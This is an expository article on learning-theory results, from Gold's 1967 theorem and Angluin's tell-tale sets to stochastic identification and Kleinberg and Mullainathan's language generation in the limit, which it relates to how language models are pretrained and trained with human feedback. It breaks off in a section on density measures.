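# Does learning from human feedback escape the limits on learning a language from examples?

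## What did Gold prove, and what does human feedback add to the examples?

Language identification in the limit is a mathematical model of learning from examples. E. Mark Gold published it in 1967, partly to study how children learn to speak. He proved that a learner given only correct examples cannot learn some quite simple families of languages, however many examples it gets. The result bears on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because developers first train them on huge collections of human writing, in which very few sentences are marked as wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, in *Language Generation in the Limit*, use Gold's setting to ask what such a system could achieve in principle.

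After a system has trained on collected writing, people train it further by writing example answers, choosing between answers it has produced, and correcting it in conversation. To judge whether any of this supplies what Gold's learner lacked, we need his theorem to identify exactly what was missing.

### Languages, texts and guesses

In Gold's model, a language is a set of strings, and a string is a finite sequence of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The strings could be the grammatical sentences of English, the valid programs of a programming language, or all the acceptable answers to all possible questions. They could also be numerals, as in a simple example that includes the finite set {0,…,c} for each natural number c, giving {0}, {0,1}, {0,1,2} and so on, along with the set N of all natural numbers. Together these sets form a class of languages, which are the candidates the learner must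 be ready for. One of them is the target, and the learner knows the class but not which language in it is the target.

The learner receives a text, which here means an endless list of examples in which every string of the target eventually appears and no other string does. The strings can come in any order and can repeat, so a text for {0,1,2} might begin 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0. Gold also considered a more informative source, the informant, which is an endless list of all strings, each truthfully labeled as in the target or not.

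After each new item, the learner guesses a language. It identifies the target in the limit if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it names the target and never changes its answer. To identify the class, a single learner must do this for every language in the class and on every text for that language.

This standard is lenient because the learner may make a million mistakes, has no deadline, and need not know that it has finished. But nobody tells it whether a guess was right. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, compares the learner to a scientist, whose observations sometimes contradict a hypothesis but never confirm one.

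Under these rules, the running example is hard only because the class contains both N and all the sets {0,…,c}. Without N, the learner can always guess {0,…,m}, where m is the largest number so far. If the target is {0,…,c}, then c must eventually appear, and the guess is right from then on. *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) includes essentially this chain of sets among its examples of learnable classes. If N is the only candidate, the learner can guess N every time.

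### The proof on the running example

No learner can identify the class made up of N and all the sets {0,…,c}. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the argument for any infinite chain of growing languages together with their union. For these sets of numbers, the argument is as follows.

A learner is any fixed rule that turns each finite list of examples into a guess. For any such rule, an adversary tries to make it fail by building a text in stages.

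- At stage 0 the adversary lists 0, 0, 0, … and continues until the learner names {0}.
- At stage 1 it lists 1, 0, 1, 0, … until the learner names {0,1}.
- At stage c it lists c and then cycles through the numbers from 0 to c, until the learner names {0,…,c}. Then stage c+1 begins.

Either some stage goes on forever or every stage comes to an end.

Suppose stage c goes on forever. The adversary's list then contains every number from 0 to c and nothing else, since the earlier stages used only smaller numbers, so it is a proper text for {0,…,c}. But the stage would have ended if the learner had named {0,…,c}, so the learner never names it during the stage and therefore fails on a finite set.

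Suppose instead that every stage ends. Each number c appears at the start of stage c, so the whole list is a text for N. The learner names {0}, then {0,1}, then {0,1,2}, and so on. It therefore changes its guess infinitely often and fails to learn the infinite set N, which completes the proof.

Guessing N early doesn't help the learner, because the adversary enlarges the set only when the learner names the current finite one, {0,…,c}. If the learner keeps guessing N, the adversary keeps cycling through 0 to c. The target is then {0,…,c}, so the guess is wrong, but no example will ever contradict it.

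Subtler strategies do no better. Suppose the learner guesses N while new numbers keep coming, but falls back on {0,…,m} whenever a thousand turns have brought nothing new. This strategy treats the absence of new numbers as evidence. It works for every finite target but fails for N, because the adversary can repeat old numbers until the learner falls back, then present a new one, and keep doing this forever. The learner keeps changing its guess, so it never settles on N. Johnson makes this point against several psychologists and philosophers who had thought that such indirect evidence, or a built-in preference for simple hypotheses, would get around the theorem. A more powerful computer does not help either, because the proof covers every rule for guessing and puts no limit on the learner's memory or computing time.

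The learner is a fixed rule, so a list of examples that defeats it exists mathematically, whether or not anyone could find it in practice. This matters when applying Gold's theorem outside mathematics, because the theorem shows that each learner has at least one such list, but not how often a learner would encounter one.

Gold's own theorem concerns a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Many familiar classes do, including the regular languages, which the simplest kind of abstract machine can recognise, and the context-free languages, which linguists and programmers describe with phrase-structure rules. According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner can identify even the large class of context-sensitive languages from an informant, but cannot identify the regular languages from a text.

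### Tell-tale sets

Gold's theorem shows that no learner can identify certain classes of languages. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the property that separates identifiable classes from the rest. A tell-tale set for a language L is a finite set of strings from L that no smaller language in the class contains in full, where "smaller" means lying wholly inside L and lacking some of its strings. A countable class (one whose members can be listed first, second, third and so on) is identifiable from text exactly when every language in it has a tell-tale set, provided the learner need not be a computer program.

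In the running example, {0,…,c} has a tell-tale set whose only member is c. Every language in the class that contains c contains all of {0,…,c}, so none of them is smaller than {0,…,c}. The set N has no tell-tale set. If m is the largest number in a finite collection, then {0,…,m} contains the whole collection, belongs to the class, and is smaller than N. So however many examples the learner has seen, they fit both N and some finite set in the class.

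If a learner can identify every language in a class, each language L in the class must have a tell-tale set. Some finite list of strings from L must fix the learner's guess, so that no further strings from L can change it. Otherwise, the adversary could keep finding strings of L that change the guess and mix them into a complete listing of L, producing a text for L on which the guess never settles. Shafer calls the list that fixes the guess a locking sequence. Its strings form a tell-tale set, because if a smaller language in the class contained them all, the adversary could present the list, continue with strings from the smaller language only, and leave the learner stuck on L.

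Conversely, when the condition holds, a learner can succeed by listing the candidate languages in a fixed order and guessing the first one that contains every example so far and whose tell-tale set has fully appeared. The target eventually passes both checks. A wrong candidate earlier in the list cannot pass both forever. If it lacks some string of the target, that string will eventually appear and rule it out. Otherwise it contains the whole target and more, so by definition its tell-tale set cannot lie inside the target and will never fully appear.

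Shafer reads Angluin's theorem as showing that over-generalisation is the only obstacle, because a guess that is too small is refuted by the next example it leaves out, while no example can refute a guess that is too large. If the learner must be a computer program, Angluin also requires a program that lists the tell-tale set of each language, though it need not indicate when the list is complete. A computable learner cannot always succeed by avoiding guesses that are too large. Lange and colleagues present a class that a program can identify in the limit, but only if it sometimes makes such guesses and withdraws them even though no example has contradicted them.

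The obstacle can arise even when every language in the class is infinite. Shafer gives the class of all sets that contain every natural number except one. A learner can identify these sets by guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. Adding N, the set of all natural numbers, makes the class unlearnable. Any finite collection of numbers leaves some number out, and the set that lacks only that number contains the whole collection but is a proper subset of N.

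### A theorem about classes, and a rich class that escapes it

Learnability in Gold's sense is only a meaningful property of a class of languages, because any single language is trivially learnable by a learner that names it every time, whatever the examples. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that some languages are too complicated to learn from examples. Johnson found this mistake in several well-known books on language and the mind, one of which attributed the supposed difficulty to relative clauses. Whether a class is learnable depends on how its languages are nested, not on how many there are. An infinite class in which no two languages share a string is easy to learn, because the first example identifies the language.

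The pattern languages show how much a learner can do from text alone when those inclusions are harmless. A pattern is a string of ordinary symbols and variables, such as 0x1yx. Its language consists of all the strings made by replacing each variable with a non-empty string of ordinary symbols, using the same string for every occurrence of a variable. In an example from Zeugmann's *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning* (2005), replacing x with 10 and y with 01 gives 01010110. There are infinitely many pattern languages, and most of them are infinite sets. Some cannot be generated by any context-free grammar, such as the language of the pattern xx, which contains every string made of two identical halves.

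Angluin proved that a learner can identify all pattern languages from text. One argument starts from the fact that a pattern is never longer than the strings it produces, since every variable stands for at least one symbol. There are only finitely many patterns up to a given length, ignoring the names of variables, so each string belongs to only finitely many pattern languages. Every pattern language L therefore has a tell-tale set. It consists of any one string w in L and, for each pattern language that contains w and is a proper subset of L, one string of L that the subset lacks. This set is finite, and no proper subset of L in the class contains it. The construction fails in the running example because the number 0 belongs to every language in the class.

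Small changes to the class undo the result. If variables may also stand for the empty string, a pattern can be much longer than the strings it produces, and the counting argument fails. Whether this wider class is learnable remained open for many years until, as Lange and colleagues report, Daniel Reidenbach proved that for alphabets of several sizes it is not learnable from text. A learner can still identify unions of pattern languages if the number of languages in each union has a limit fixed beforehand, but Zeugmann notes that no learner can without such a limit. A pattern without variables produces just one string, so unbounded unions include every finite language. They also include the infinite language of all non-empty strings, which the single variable x produces, and Gold proved that no learner can identify a class containing every finite language and an infinite one from text.

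So prior knowledge about the class can replace negative examples. Gold's theorem does not settle whether human languages form a class with tell-tale sets, which is a long-standing dispute about how children learn language.

### What a language model gets from people

Developers usually train a chatbot in several steps, each of which gives the learner a different kind of evidence. To compare them, suppose the target is {0,1,2} and the learner currently guesses N, which is too large but which no text can rule out.

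Training begins with pretraining, in which the model reads an enormous body of writing and at every point predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Each sentence gives the learner a correct example, or a nearly correct one, since people's writing contains errors. In the running example, the learner sees 0, 2, 1, 1, 2, all of which fit N.

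The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on these in the same way as before. If a prompt and its answer count as one string, a demonstration is again a correct example. But the target has changed from what people write, as in pretraining, to the much narrower set of what a good assistant should answer. Much of the pretraining material lies outside that set, so it is not a text for the new target.

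A demonstration can be far more informative than a bare sentence because it comes with a situation, a request and perhaps an explanation, but Gold's theorem still covers a learner who receives it. Johnson points out that the strings in Gold's model can carry any amount of information about meaning, context and social setting. If the enriched languages still include a growing chain and its union, the same adversary defeats the learners it defeated before.

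Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, brings in a new kind of signal. The model produces two or more answers to a prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many such comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a second model that gives every answer a numerical score. In the common version the scores are meant to predict the person's choices: if answer A scores d points more than answer B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

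1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers normally maximise the average score minus a penalty, which is a constant times a measure of how far the language model has drifted from the fine-tuned model. The reward model replaces the human judge at this stage, and people have never read most of the answers it scores.

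A comparison shows which of two answers is better, but not whether either is acceptable. The formula has the same gap, since adding ten points to every score doesn't change its predictions. In the running example, a judge may prefer 2 to 5 because 5 is outside the target, but a judge who merely likes small numbers would make the same choice even if the target were N, which contains both numbers.

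Conversation with users adds other kinds of signals. A thumbs-up on an answer is roughly a "yes", meaning that the string is in the target, and a thumbs-down is roughly a "no". A single "no" to the number 3 rules out N, which no number of correct examples could do, as well as every finite set that contains 3. A user may also correct the model by supplying a better answer. If the model offers 5 and the user replies that it should have been 2, then 5 is out and 2 is in, so only {0,1,2}, {0,1,2,3} and {0,…,4} remain. Such replies often stay within the conversation as part of the model's input, and they change the model itself only if the developer later trains on them.

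### The assumptions that could give way

Gold's conclusion rests on several assumptions at once, and human feedback touches only some of them.

The theorem lets an adversary choose the order of the examples, which doesn't happen in ordinary writing. Clark (2001), in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, argues that if sentences come from an ergodic random process, roughly one whose long-run frequencies settle to stable values, then nearly all the classes of languages that interest linguists become identifiable with probability one. Johnson reports that Gold himself had already found another exception. If a program of a certain restricted type must produce the text, and the learner may answer with a program that lists the language, then a learner can identify every language that any program can list, because it can in effect look for the program that produced the text. Neither result involves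 feedback, so a language model's success doesn't prove that feedback made the difference.

Gold's result also depends on his definition of success. He requires the learner to identify the exact language from every possible text, which is stricter than everyday learning, but gives it unlimited time, which is more lenient. Johnson thinks this mismatch removes most of the theorem's psychological interest, and compares it with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which doesn't stop a pocket calculator from working. The definition also doesn't fit chatbots, because users want acceptable answers and don't ask a chatbot to name a language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead require the learner to produce new correct strings. With that change alone, and still without feedback, an algorithm can succeed for every countable list of infinite languages.

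The remaining assumptions concern the feedback, starting with its content. Yes-or-no labels can correct over-generalisation because they can refute a guess that is too large, which an extra demonstration cannot do. Comparisons fall somewhere between the two, depending on how the judge's preferences relate to membership in the target language.

The number of labels also matters. An informant eventually labels every string, but human annotators stop at some point. Suppose that in the running example they label the numbers from 0 to 1,000 and answer "yes" each time. The correct set could still be N or any set {0,…,n} with n at least 1,000, so the adversary can start the proof again from there.

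Finally, the labels have to be true. An informant's labels are true by definition, but people make mistakes. If the target is {0,1,2} and someone wrongly says "no" to 1, a learner that trusts every label must discard every language containing 1, including the target. That leaves only {0}, and once 2 appears among the examples, no language in the class fits all the data.

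## Does the limit disappear when examples are drawn at random?

The adversary in Gold's proof wins by withholding strings until the learner has committed to a guess. A source that draws examples at random from a fixed probability distribution can't do this. Every string in the target language has some chance of appearing at each draw, so the longer a string fails to appear, the more likely it seems that it isn't in the language. Linguists call this indirect negative evidence. It could replace the missing "no" answers if the learner knows how long a string should take to appear.

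### How absence becomes evidence

One class of languages contains the set of all non-empty strings of a's and, for each k, the finite set of those strings with length 1 to k. These languages are nested in the same way as N and the sets {0,…,c}, so no learner can identify the class from every text. Now suppose the learner knows that, if the language is the infinite one, a string of length n has probability 2^(−n), so about half the examples have length 1, a quarter have length 2, and so on.

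Under that distribution, an example has length 5 or less with probability 31/32, so the chance that 200 independent examples contain none longer than 5 is (31/32)^200, or about 0.2%. Suppose the finite set with maximum length 5 uses the same proportions, scaled up to add to one. Each example of length 5 or less is then 32/31 times as probable under the finite set as under the infinite one, and a sequence of 200 such examples is about 570 times as probable. These examples are strong evidence against the infinite language, even though none of them contradicts it.

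Identification requires the learner to eventually stop changing its answer, so a guess that is probably right at one moment is not enough. Under one rule that achieves this, the learner compares m, the length of the longest string so far, with half the base-2 logarithm of t, the number of examples so far. If m is smaller, the learner names the finite set of strings up to length m. Otherwise it names the infinite set.

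- If the target is finite with maximum length k, the threshold passes k once t exceeds 4^k. The longest string also turns up sooner or later, and from then on the guess is right.
- If the target is infinite, the chance of a wrong guess after t examples is at most (1 − 1/√t)^t, which is below e^(−√t). These chances have a finite sum over all t, and it follows that with probability one the learner makes only finitely many mistakes.

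When examples are drawn at random, falling back on a finite set after a long wait works because the learner knows how long to wait. The same strategy failed against Gold's adversary.

### An unknown distribution brings the adversary back

Suppose instead that strings with lengths above 5 have a combined probability of only one in 10,000 in the infinite language. Then 200 examples will contain no such strings 98% of the time, so their absence means very little. A larger sample would help with this distribution, but another distribution could make the long strings even rarer.

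An adversary who chooses the distribution can defeat any learner, even without controlling the order of the examples. Suppose a learner can identify every finite set, whatever the distribution. The adversary starts with a source that produces only the string a. After some number of examples, t₁, the learner names {a} with probability at least 0.9. The adversary then gives aa a probability so small that it will almost certainly not appear in the first t₁ examples. The learner must eventually name {a, aa} under this new source, and after some larger number of examples, t₂, it does so with probability at least 0.9. The adversary then adds aaa, rarely enough to stay out of the first t₂ examples, and continues in the same way.

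These sources converge on a single distribution that gives every string of a's a positive probability. If the additions are small enough, they change the outcome at each of the times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on with probability at most 0.1. So at each of these times, the learner names a finite set with probability at least 0.8, although the target is infinite. Gold's proof uses the same argument, except that it delays new strings instead of making them rare.

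Dana Angluin proved the general result in 1988. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, restate it for any countable class that fails her tell-tale condition. For every learner, there is a distribution that gives positive probability to exactly the strings of some target language, and on which the learner fails with probability at least one third. This leaves open whether some learner could succeed two thirds of the time. Kapur and Bilardi, in *Learning of Indexed Language Families from Stochastic Input*, largely answer this question for families in which a program can decide membership. They show that if a learner succeeds with probability above one half on every distribution, the family is already learnable from all texts.

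Conversely, an endless random sample contains every string of the target with probability one, which makes it a text. A learner that works on all texts therefore also works on random examples. If the distribution is unrestricted, random sampling doesn't change which classes are learnable.

Randomness does help when the learner must also satisfy differential privacy, the setting studied in *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Differential privacy requires that changing any one example barely alter the probabilities of the learner's outputs. When an adversary orders the examples, a private learner cannot identify even a class of two infinite languages, one inside the other. The adversary may show the string that tells them apart only once, and a private learner's output can't depend that much on one example. A random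 source keeps repeating that string, and private learners can then identify exactly the classes that satisfy Angluin's condition. But an ordinary learner can identify these same classes without random examples.

### What the learner must know about the source

Gold's own exception, which requires the text to come from a restricted type of program, involves no chance. The program must be primitive recursive, which roughly means that each loop's maximum number of repetitions is set before it starts, so the program always finishes. Gold's adversary can't defeat a learner that searches for this program, because the adversary would have to compute the learner's guesses to react to them, and no program of the restricted type can do that. Horning (1969), in *A Study of Grammatical Inference*, reports that Gold found such texts more powerful than any of the informants he considered.

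The result doesn't carry over to random examples. If a source can produce more than one string, any particular endless sequence of independent draws from it has probability zero. There are only countably many programs, so with probability one, no program produces the text.

Horning proved a theorem that does cover random examples. His candidates are probabilistic context-free grammars, which attach a probability to each alternative in each rule and so fix a probability for every string. The theorem has these conditions:

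- The learner has a list of the candidate grammars, arranged roughly from most to least probable before any data arrive, and can compute this prior probability for each.
- No grammar derives the same string in two ways.
- The source is one of the candidates and draws its strings independently.

The procedure multiplies each grammar's prior probability by the probability that grammar gives the sample, and picks the grammar with the highest result. Horning proved that the chance of picking any grammar but the best falls below any given level once the sample is large enough. The best grammar is the one with the highest prior among those that give every string the same probability as the source does. A poor prior delays convergence but doesn't prevent it, as long as it gives the right grammar a probability above zero. The guarantee is slightly weaker than Gold's because it bounds the chance of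 error at each sample size but doesn't ensure that the guesses ever stop changing.

One of Horning's examples shows how this procedure avoids guessing a language that is too large. The sample has ten strings of a's and b's, 32 symbols in all, and every string has an even number of a's. One grammar generates all strings and has a prior probability of 2^(−15). A second, more complicated grammar generates only the strings with an even number of a's, and its prior is 2^(−23), which is 256 times lower. But the first grammar divides its probability among four choices at every symbol, and the second among only three, so the second makes the sample (4/3)^32, or about 10,000, times as probable. After accounting for its lower prior, the second grammar is still roughly forty times as probable as the first.

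This argument does not depend on grammars. Suppose the learner knows a numbered list of distributions, and the examples are drawn from one of them. The learner can guess the first distribution on the list whose probabilities all lie within some tolerance of the observed frequencies, and shrink the tolerance slowly as examples accumulate. From some point on, the true distribution always passes this test and every different distribution before it on the list fails, so the learner settles on the true distribution and therefore on the language. The positive half of Angluin's 1988 work is a result of this kind. It requires a single program that can compute every probability in the list to any desired accuracy, so that the learner can also be a program.

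Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, assume less. Given a list of languages for which a program can decide whether any string belongs to each language, they require only a way to compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. Their learner then succeeds with probability one for any such list. In the example with strings of a's, it would be enough to know that length n has probability at least 4^(−n) when all lengths are allowed, though the learner would have to wait longer before giving up on the infinite set.

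These conditions also qualify Clark's conclusion that an ergodic source makes nearly all linguistically interesting classes learnable. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are already ergodic, and Angluin's negative theorem applies to them. The learner therefore needs to know something about what the frequencies can be, even when they converge. Independence matters little, since Horning remarks that almost the same proof works for strings that depend on one another, as long as their relative frequencies converge properly.

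### How fast identification happens

A learner that is guaranteed to succeed in the limit could still learn too slowly to be useful. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore asked how the chance of naming a wrong language falls as the number of independent examples, n, grows. They excluded classes in which no two languages share a string, since one example is enough to identify the language in those classes.

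If a class satisfies Angluin's condition, the error after n draws can fall almost exponentially, as fast as e^(−g(n)) for any function g that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n. No learner can do better than e^(−n), up to constants, because two languages may share a string that has probability one half under each. All n draws are then that string with probability 2^(−n), and the learner has to guess between the languages. If the class fails the condition, no rate is possible, because for every learner the error keeps returning to around one half or more under some distribution, however large the sample.

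Kalavasis and colleagues get the fast rate by voting. They split the sample into batches, apply to each batch a learner that works on all texts, and choose the language on which at least five sevenths of the batches agree. When each batch is large enough for the learner to be right six times in seven, the chance that the vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of batches. The necessary batch size depends on the unknown distribution, so the batches have to grow slowly with n, which makes the rate only almost exponential. For classes that contain finitely many languages, or only finite languages, they get an exactly exponential rate by other methods.

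Even at an exponential rate, learning can take many examples, because the constants in the rate depend on the distribution. Suppose the class contains the languages {a} and {a, aa}, the target is {a, aa}, and aa has a probability of one in a million. After a million examples, there is still a 37% chance that the learner has seen only a.

Kalavasis and colleagues also consider random examples with truthful labels, drawn from a distribution that gives every possible string, correct or not, a positive probability. Every countable class then becomes identifiable at an exactly exponential rate. Any wrong candidate, even one that is too large, differs from the target on some string, and that string will eventually be drawn with its label. So if nothing else is known about the distribution, the labels make the classes Gold excluded identifiable, and random sampling only makes it possible to measure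 how quickly they are identified.

### When no candidate fits the data

All of these results assume that the examples come from one of the candidate languages. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) instead let the data come from any distribution. There may then be no true language to identify, so they score a language by its miss rate, the chance that a new example falls outside it.

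Their weaker goal is to bring the learner's expected miss rate down to the lowest in the class. This can be done almost exponentially fast for every countable class, provided that some language attains the lowest miss rate. No language does if, for example, the class contains every set {0,…,c} but not N, and the examples range over all the natural numbers, because each larger set has a lower miss rate. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju construct a class for which progress can be arbitrarily slow when no language attains the lowest miss rate.

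This goal is much easier than Gold's because it doesn't penalise over-generalisation. In the class consisting of N and all the sets {0,…,c}, a learner can name N every time and get a perfect score. The stricter goal, minimal identification, is to name a language that has the lowest miss rate and contains no smaller language that does equally well. Learners can achieve this almost exponentially fast if at least one of the best languages has a tell-tale set made up entirely of strings that can occur in the data. It isn't enough for every language in the class to have some tell-tale set. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju give such a class in which any deterministic learner that succeeds on all the distributions covered by the guarantee must fail nearly half the time, at infinitely many sample sizes, on some other distribution.

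Even minimal identification may not recover the language that people intended. Suppose the intended language is {0,1,2}, but one example in a hundred is a misprinted 7. The set {0,1,2} misses 1% of the data and {0,…,7} misses none, so the right answer by this standard is {0,…,7}, which includes the misprint and four numbers that nobody wrote. If misprints can produce any number, however rarely, only N has a miss rate of zero. N has no tell-tale set, so the guarantee no longer applies, and N would be the wrong answer for anyone who wanted {0,1,2}.

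### Predicting the text without naming the language

In a 2007 paper on the "ideal learning" of natural language, Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi kept the positive examples but changed the task from naming a language to predicting what comes next. At each point in a text, their learner assigns probabilities to the possible continuations, as a language model does in pretraining. They assume that some program can compute the probabilities with which the source produces its text, but the learner doesn't know which program. The sentences need not be independent.

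The learner uses Ray Solomonoff's method, which averages the predictions of all such programs. Each program gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, and weight then shifts towards the programs that have predicted well. If the source's own program is K bits long, it starts with a weight of about 2^(−K). The average therefore never gives a text less than about 2^(−K) times the probability that the source gives it, which limits the learner's total prediction error. At each step of an endless text, the learner may give some probability to continuations that the source could never produce. The expected sum of these probabilities over all steps is at most about K × ln 2, or about 693 for a source with a 1,000-bit program.

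This is a strong result about over-generalisation from positive examples alone, but it is idealised, since no program can compute the average exactly. It also doesn't guarantee that the learner ever identifies the language. Suppose one source produces only strings of up to five a's, and a second does the same except that one example in a billion is longer, with every length possible. The best predictions for the two sources are almost identical, but the second language has infinitely many strings that the first lacks. A learner can predict either source extremely well without determining which one it is, because errors on very rare strings barely affect its overall accuracy. Under Gold's standard, a string that appears once in a billion examples matters as much as the most common one.

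We also cannot recover the language by taking every string that the predictor gives a positive probability, because Solomonoff's average gives every string a positive probability. We would have to choose a cut-off, and one that excludes all the incorrect strings may also exclude rare correct ones.

### Does pretraining data meet the condition?

Gold's excluded classes become learnable from random positive examples when the learner knows in advance some restriction on how the target's strings are distributed. The learner needs a list of possible distributions, or at least a limit on how rare a correct string can be. Pretraining data aren't independent draws, since sentences in a document depend on one another and texts contain passages copied from other texts, but Horning's remark suggests that this alone does not prevent learning if the frequencies stabilize.

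The lower bound is a bigger problem. Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each has a probability of about one in a hundred given the words before it. The sentence then has a probability of about 10^(−40), and a corpus of a trillion sentences would almost certainly not contain it. The learner can infer practically nothing from its absence. The learner can infer a great deal from the absence of a whole construction, because if one sentence in 100,000 should use the construction, a trillion sentences should contain ten million cases. But to draw that inference, the learner must already group sentences by construction, as Horning's grammars do. The design of a neural network also favours some distributions over others, which may be why indirect negative evidence works as well as it seems to in practice. But nothing guarantees that a given network can represent and find the distribution behind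 human writing.

Even a learner that knew this process perfectly would know only what people write and how often. A common misspelling appears far more often than most correct sentences, and a popular falsehood appears more often than an obscure truth. If the goal is to learn which answers are correct or acceptable, frequency in the corpus is at best a rough guide.

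## Is producing valid text easier than identifying the language?

Gold's learner has to identify the target language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept his adversary, who can present the examples in any order, but replaced the learner with a generator, which only has to produce new strings from the language. At each step, the adversary shows one string from the language, and the generator then outputs one. The generator "generates in the limit" if, from some step on, every output belongs to the language and has not yet appeared among the examples. As in Gold's model, the generator gets no feedback on whether its outputs are correct. Every language in the class must be infinite, because a generator would run out of new strings from a finite one.

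When the goal is to produce valid text rather than identify the language, a single algorithm succeeds for every countable class of infinite languages, whatever the target language and the order of the examples. The infinite regular languages form one such class, and no learner can identify every language in it from text.

### How the algorithm works

A generator can fail if it lists the candidate languages and outputs strings from the first one that contains all the examples so far. A language that contains the whole target plus other strings may come before the target in the list. No example ever rules that language out, so the generator may keep choosing strings outside the target.

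Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a candidate critical if it contains all the examples so far and lies inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. At step t, their algorithm finds the last critical candidate among the first t and outputs the first string in it that has not appeared.

Suppose the list is L1, all positive whole numbers; L2, the even numbers; L3, the multiples of 4; and L4, the multiples of 8. The target is L2.

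| Step | New example | Last critical language | Output | In the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | L1 | 1 | no |
| 2 | 16 | L2 | 2 | yes |
| 3 | 24 | L3 | 4 | yes |
| 4 | 40 | L4 | 32 | yes |
| 5 | 4 | L3 | 12 | yes |
| 6 | 2 | L2 | 6 | yes |

The first output is wrong because the algorithm has considered only L1. At steps 3 to 5 it uses the wrong language, but its outputs are right because L3 and L4 lie inside L2. If the adversary held back the number 2 for a million steps, the algorithm would keep using a language that is too small and still make no mistakes.

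The general proof works the same way. Suppose the target is at place z in the list. Any earlier candidate that lacks a string of the target drops out when that string appears. There are finitely many earlier candidates, so eventually all that remain contain the whole target, which makes the target critical. Once the algorithm considers at least z candidates, the last critical language is either the target or a later one, which must lie inside the target. From then on, every output is correct, although the algorithm never determines which candidate is the target.

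A program can't always determine whether one infinite language contains another. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's program avoids this problem by comparing finite initial parts of the candidate languages and extending them until it finds a suitable output. It only needs to check whether a given string belongs to a given candidate. The candidates are known in advance, so these checks give no information about which one is the target.

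### Why this doesn't contradict Gold

No learner can identify the class that contains the set of all integers and, for each integer i, the half-line of integers from i upward. Gold's adversary can defeat any learner by starting with 0, 1, 2, … and adding the next negative number each time the learner names the current half-line.

Generating from this class is easy. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025), in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*, point out that any integer above the largest one seen so far is a safe output, because it belongs to every candidate that fits the examples. When the adversary presents −1, the learner has to change its guess, but the generator can keep counting upwards. Even if the target is the set of all integers, the generator can succeed without ever outputting a negative number.

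The difference also shows up when the examples are independent random draws. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that the error of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm then falls exponentially with the number of examples for every countable class, including classes for which no rate of identification is possible.

The theorem covers any class whose languages all have finite descriptions, such as grammars or programs, because there are only countably many such descriptions. An uncountable class may have no successful generator. Hanneke and colleagues construct two classes that each have a generator but have none when combined. *Characterizing Language Generation in the Limit* (2026) gives a condition that determines whether a class of any size has a generator. Any class that has one also has one that ignores the order and repetition of the examples.

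### Covering the whole target

A generator can be valid without being useful. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that only outputs "I am a language model". It never produces a falsehood, but it has mode collapse, meaning it misses part of what it should be able to produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm has a similar weakness, since it may have to draw its outputs from increasingly sparse subsets of the target language.

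Breadth is the opposite of mode collapse. A generator's range at a given step is the set of strings it could output at that step. The generator has breadth if, from some step on, its range includes every string of the target language that has not yet appeared. If the generator is also valid, its range matches the target exactly, apart from strings already seen.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no generator can achieve this for a class that is not identifiable, provided that a program can decide whether any given string is in the generator's range. Such a generator would give a learner the missing "no" answers. The learner could check whether each string is in the range or among the examples, and for each string this check would eventually show correctly whether it belongs to the target. At step n, the learner could name the first candidate that matches the results of the check on the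 first n strings. Every wrong candidate differs from the target on some string, so the learner would eventually identify the target, which is impossible for this class.

The condition holds for any system that builds text one token at a time, including language models, because a program can check whether each token in a string had a probability above zero. However, the theorem concerns which strings a model can output, not how often it outputs them. A language model that gives every token a nonzero probability can output every string, so it has breadth but is not valid, even if its errors are extremely rare.

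*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) removed the condition about programs and showed that valid generation with breadth requires every language in the class to have a tell-tale set. On the integers and half-lines, the adversary follows the same plan as before, but waits for the generator's range to match the current half-line rather than for a guess. The finished list contains every integer, yet the generator's range keeps shrinking back to a half-line. Conversely, a learner that has identified the target can list all its strings. So if neither the generator nor the learner has to be a program, covering the whole target is exactly as hard as identifying it.

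The demand can be weakened in several ways. One is what Charikar and Pabbaraju call exhaustive generation. If the examples stopped at any late enough step, the examples seen and the generator's past and future outputs would together cover the target, and only finitely many of the future outputs would be wrong. This is possible even for some classes that are not identifiable, such as the class that contains the set of all integers and every set that lacks exactly one integer. No generator can be both valid and broad on this class, but one that ignores the examples and outputs 0, −1, 1, −2, 2, … makes at most one mistake and eventually outputs every integer in the target.

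Exhaustive generation is possible exactly when each language has a finite part such that any smaller language in the class that contains this part lacks only finitely many of the larger language's strings. The half-lines do not meet this condition because each of them lacks infinitely many integers.

A learner given both valid and invalid text, truthfully labelled, can identify any language in a countable class. A generator can therefore cover the whole target language without errors. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as theoretical support for training on human feedback, although a finite collection of human judgements may not supply enough labels.

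### Covering a fraction of the target

A milder requirement is that the generator cover a substantial share of the target language over time. In *Density Measures for Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei (2025) put the target's strings in a fixed order and measure what share of the first n strings the generator ever outputs. As n grows, this share may keep rising and falling. The upper density is the highest level it keeps approaching, and the lower density is the lowest.

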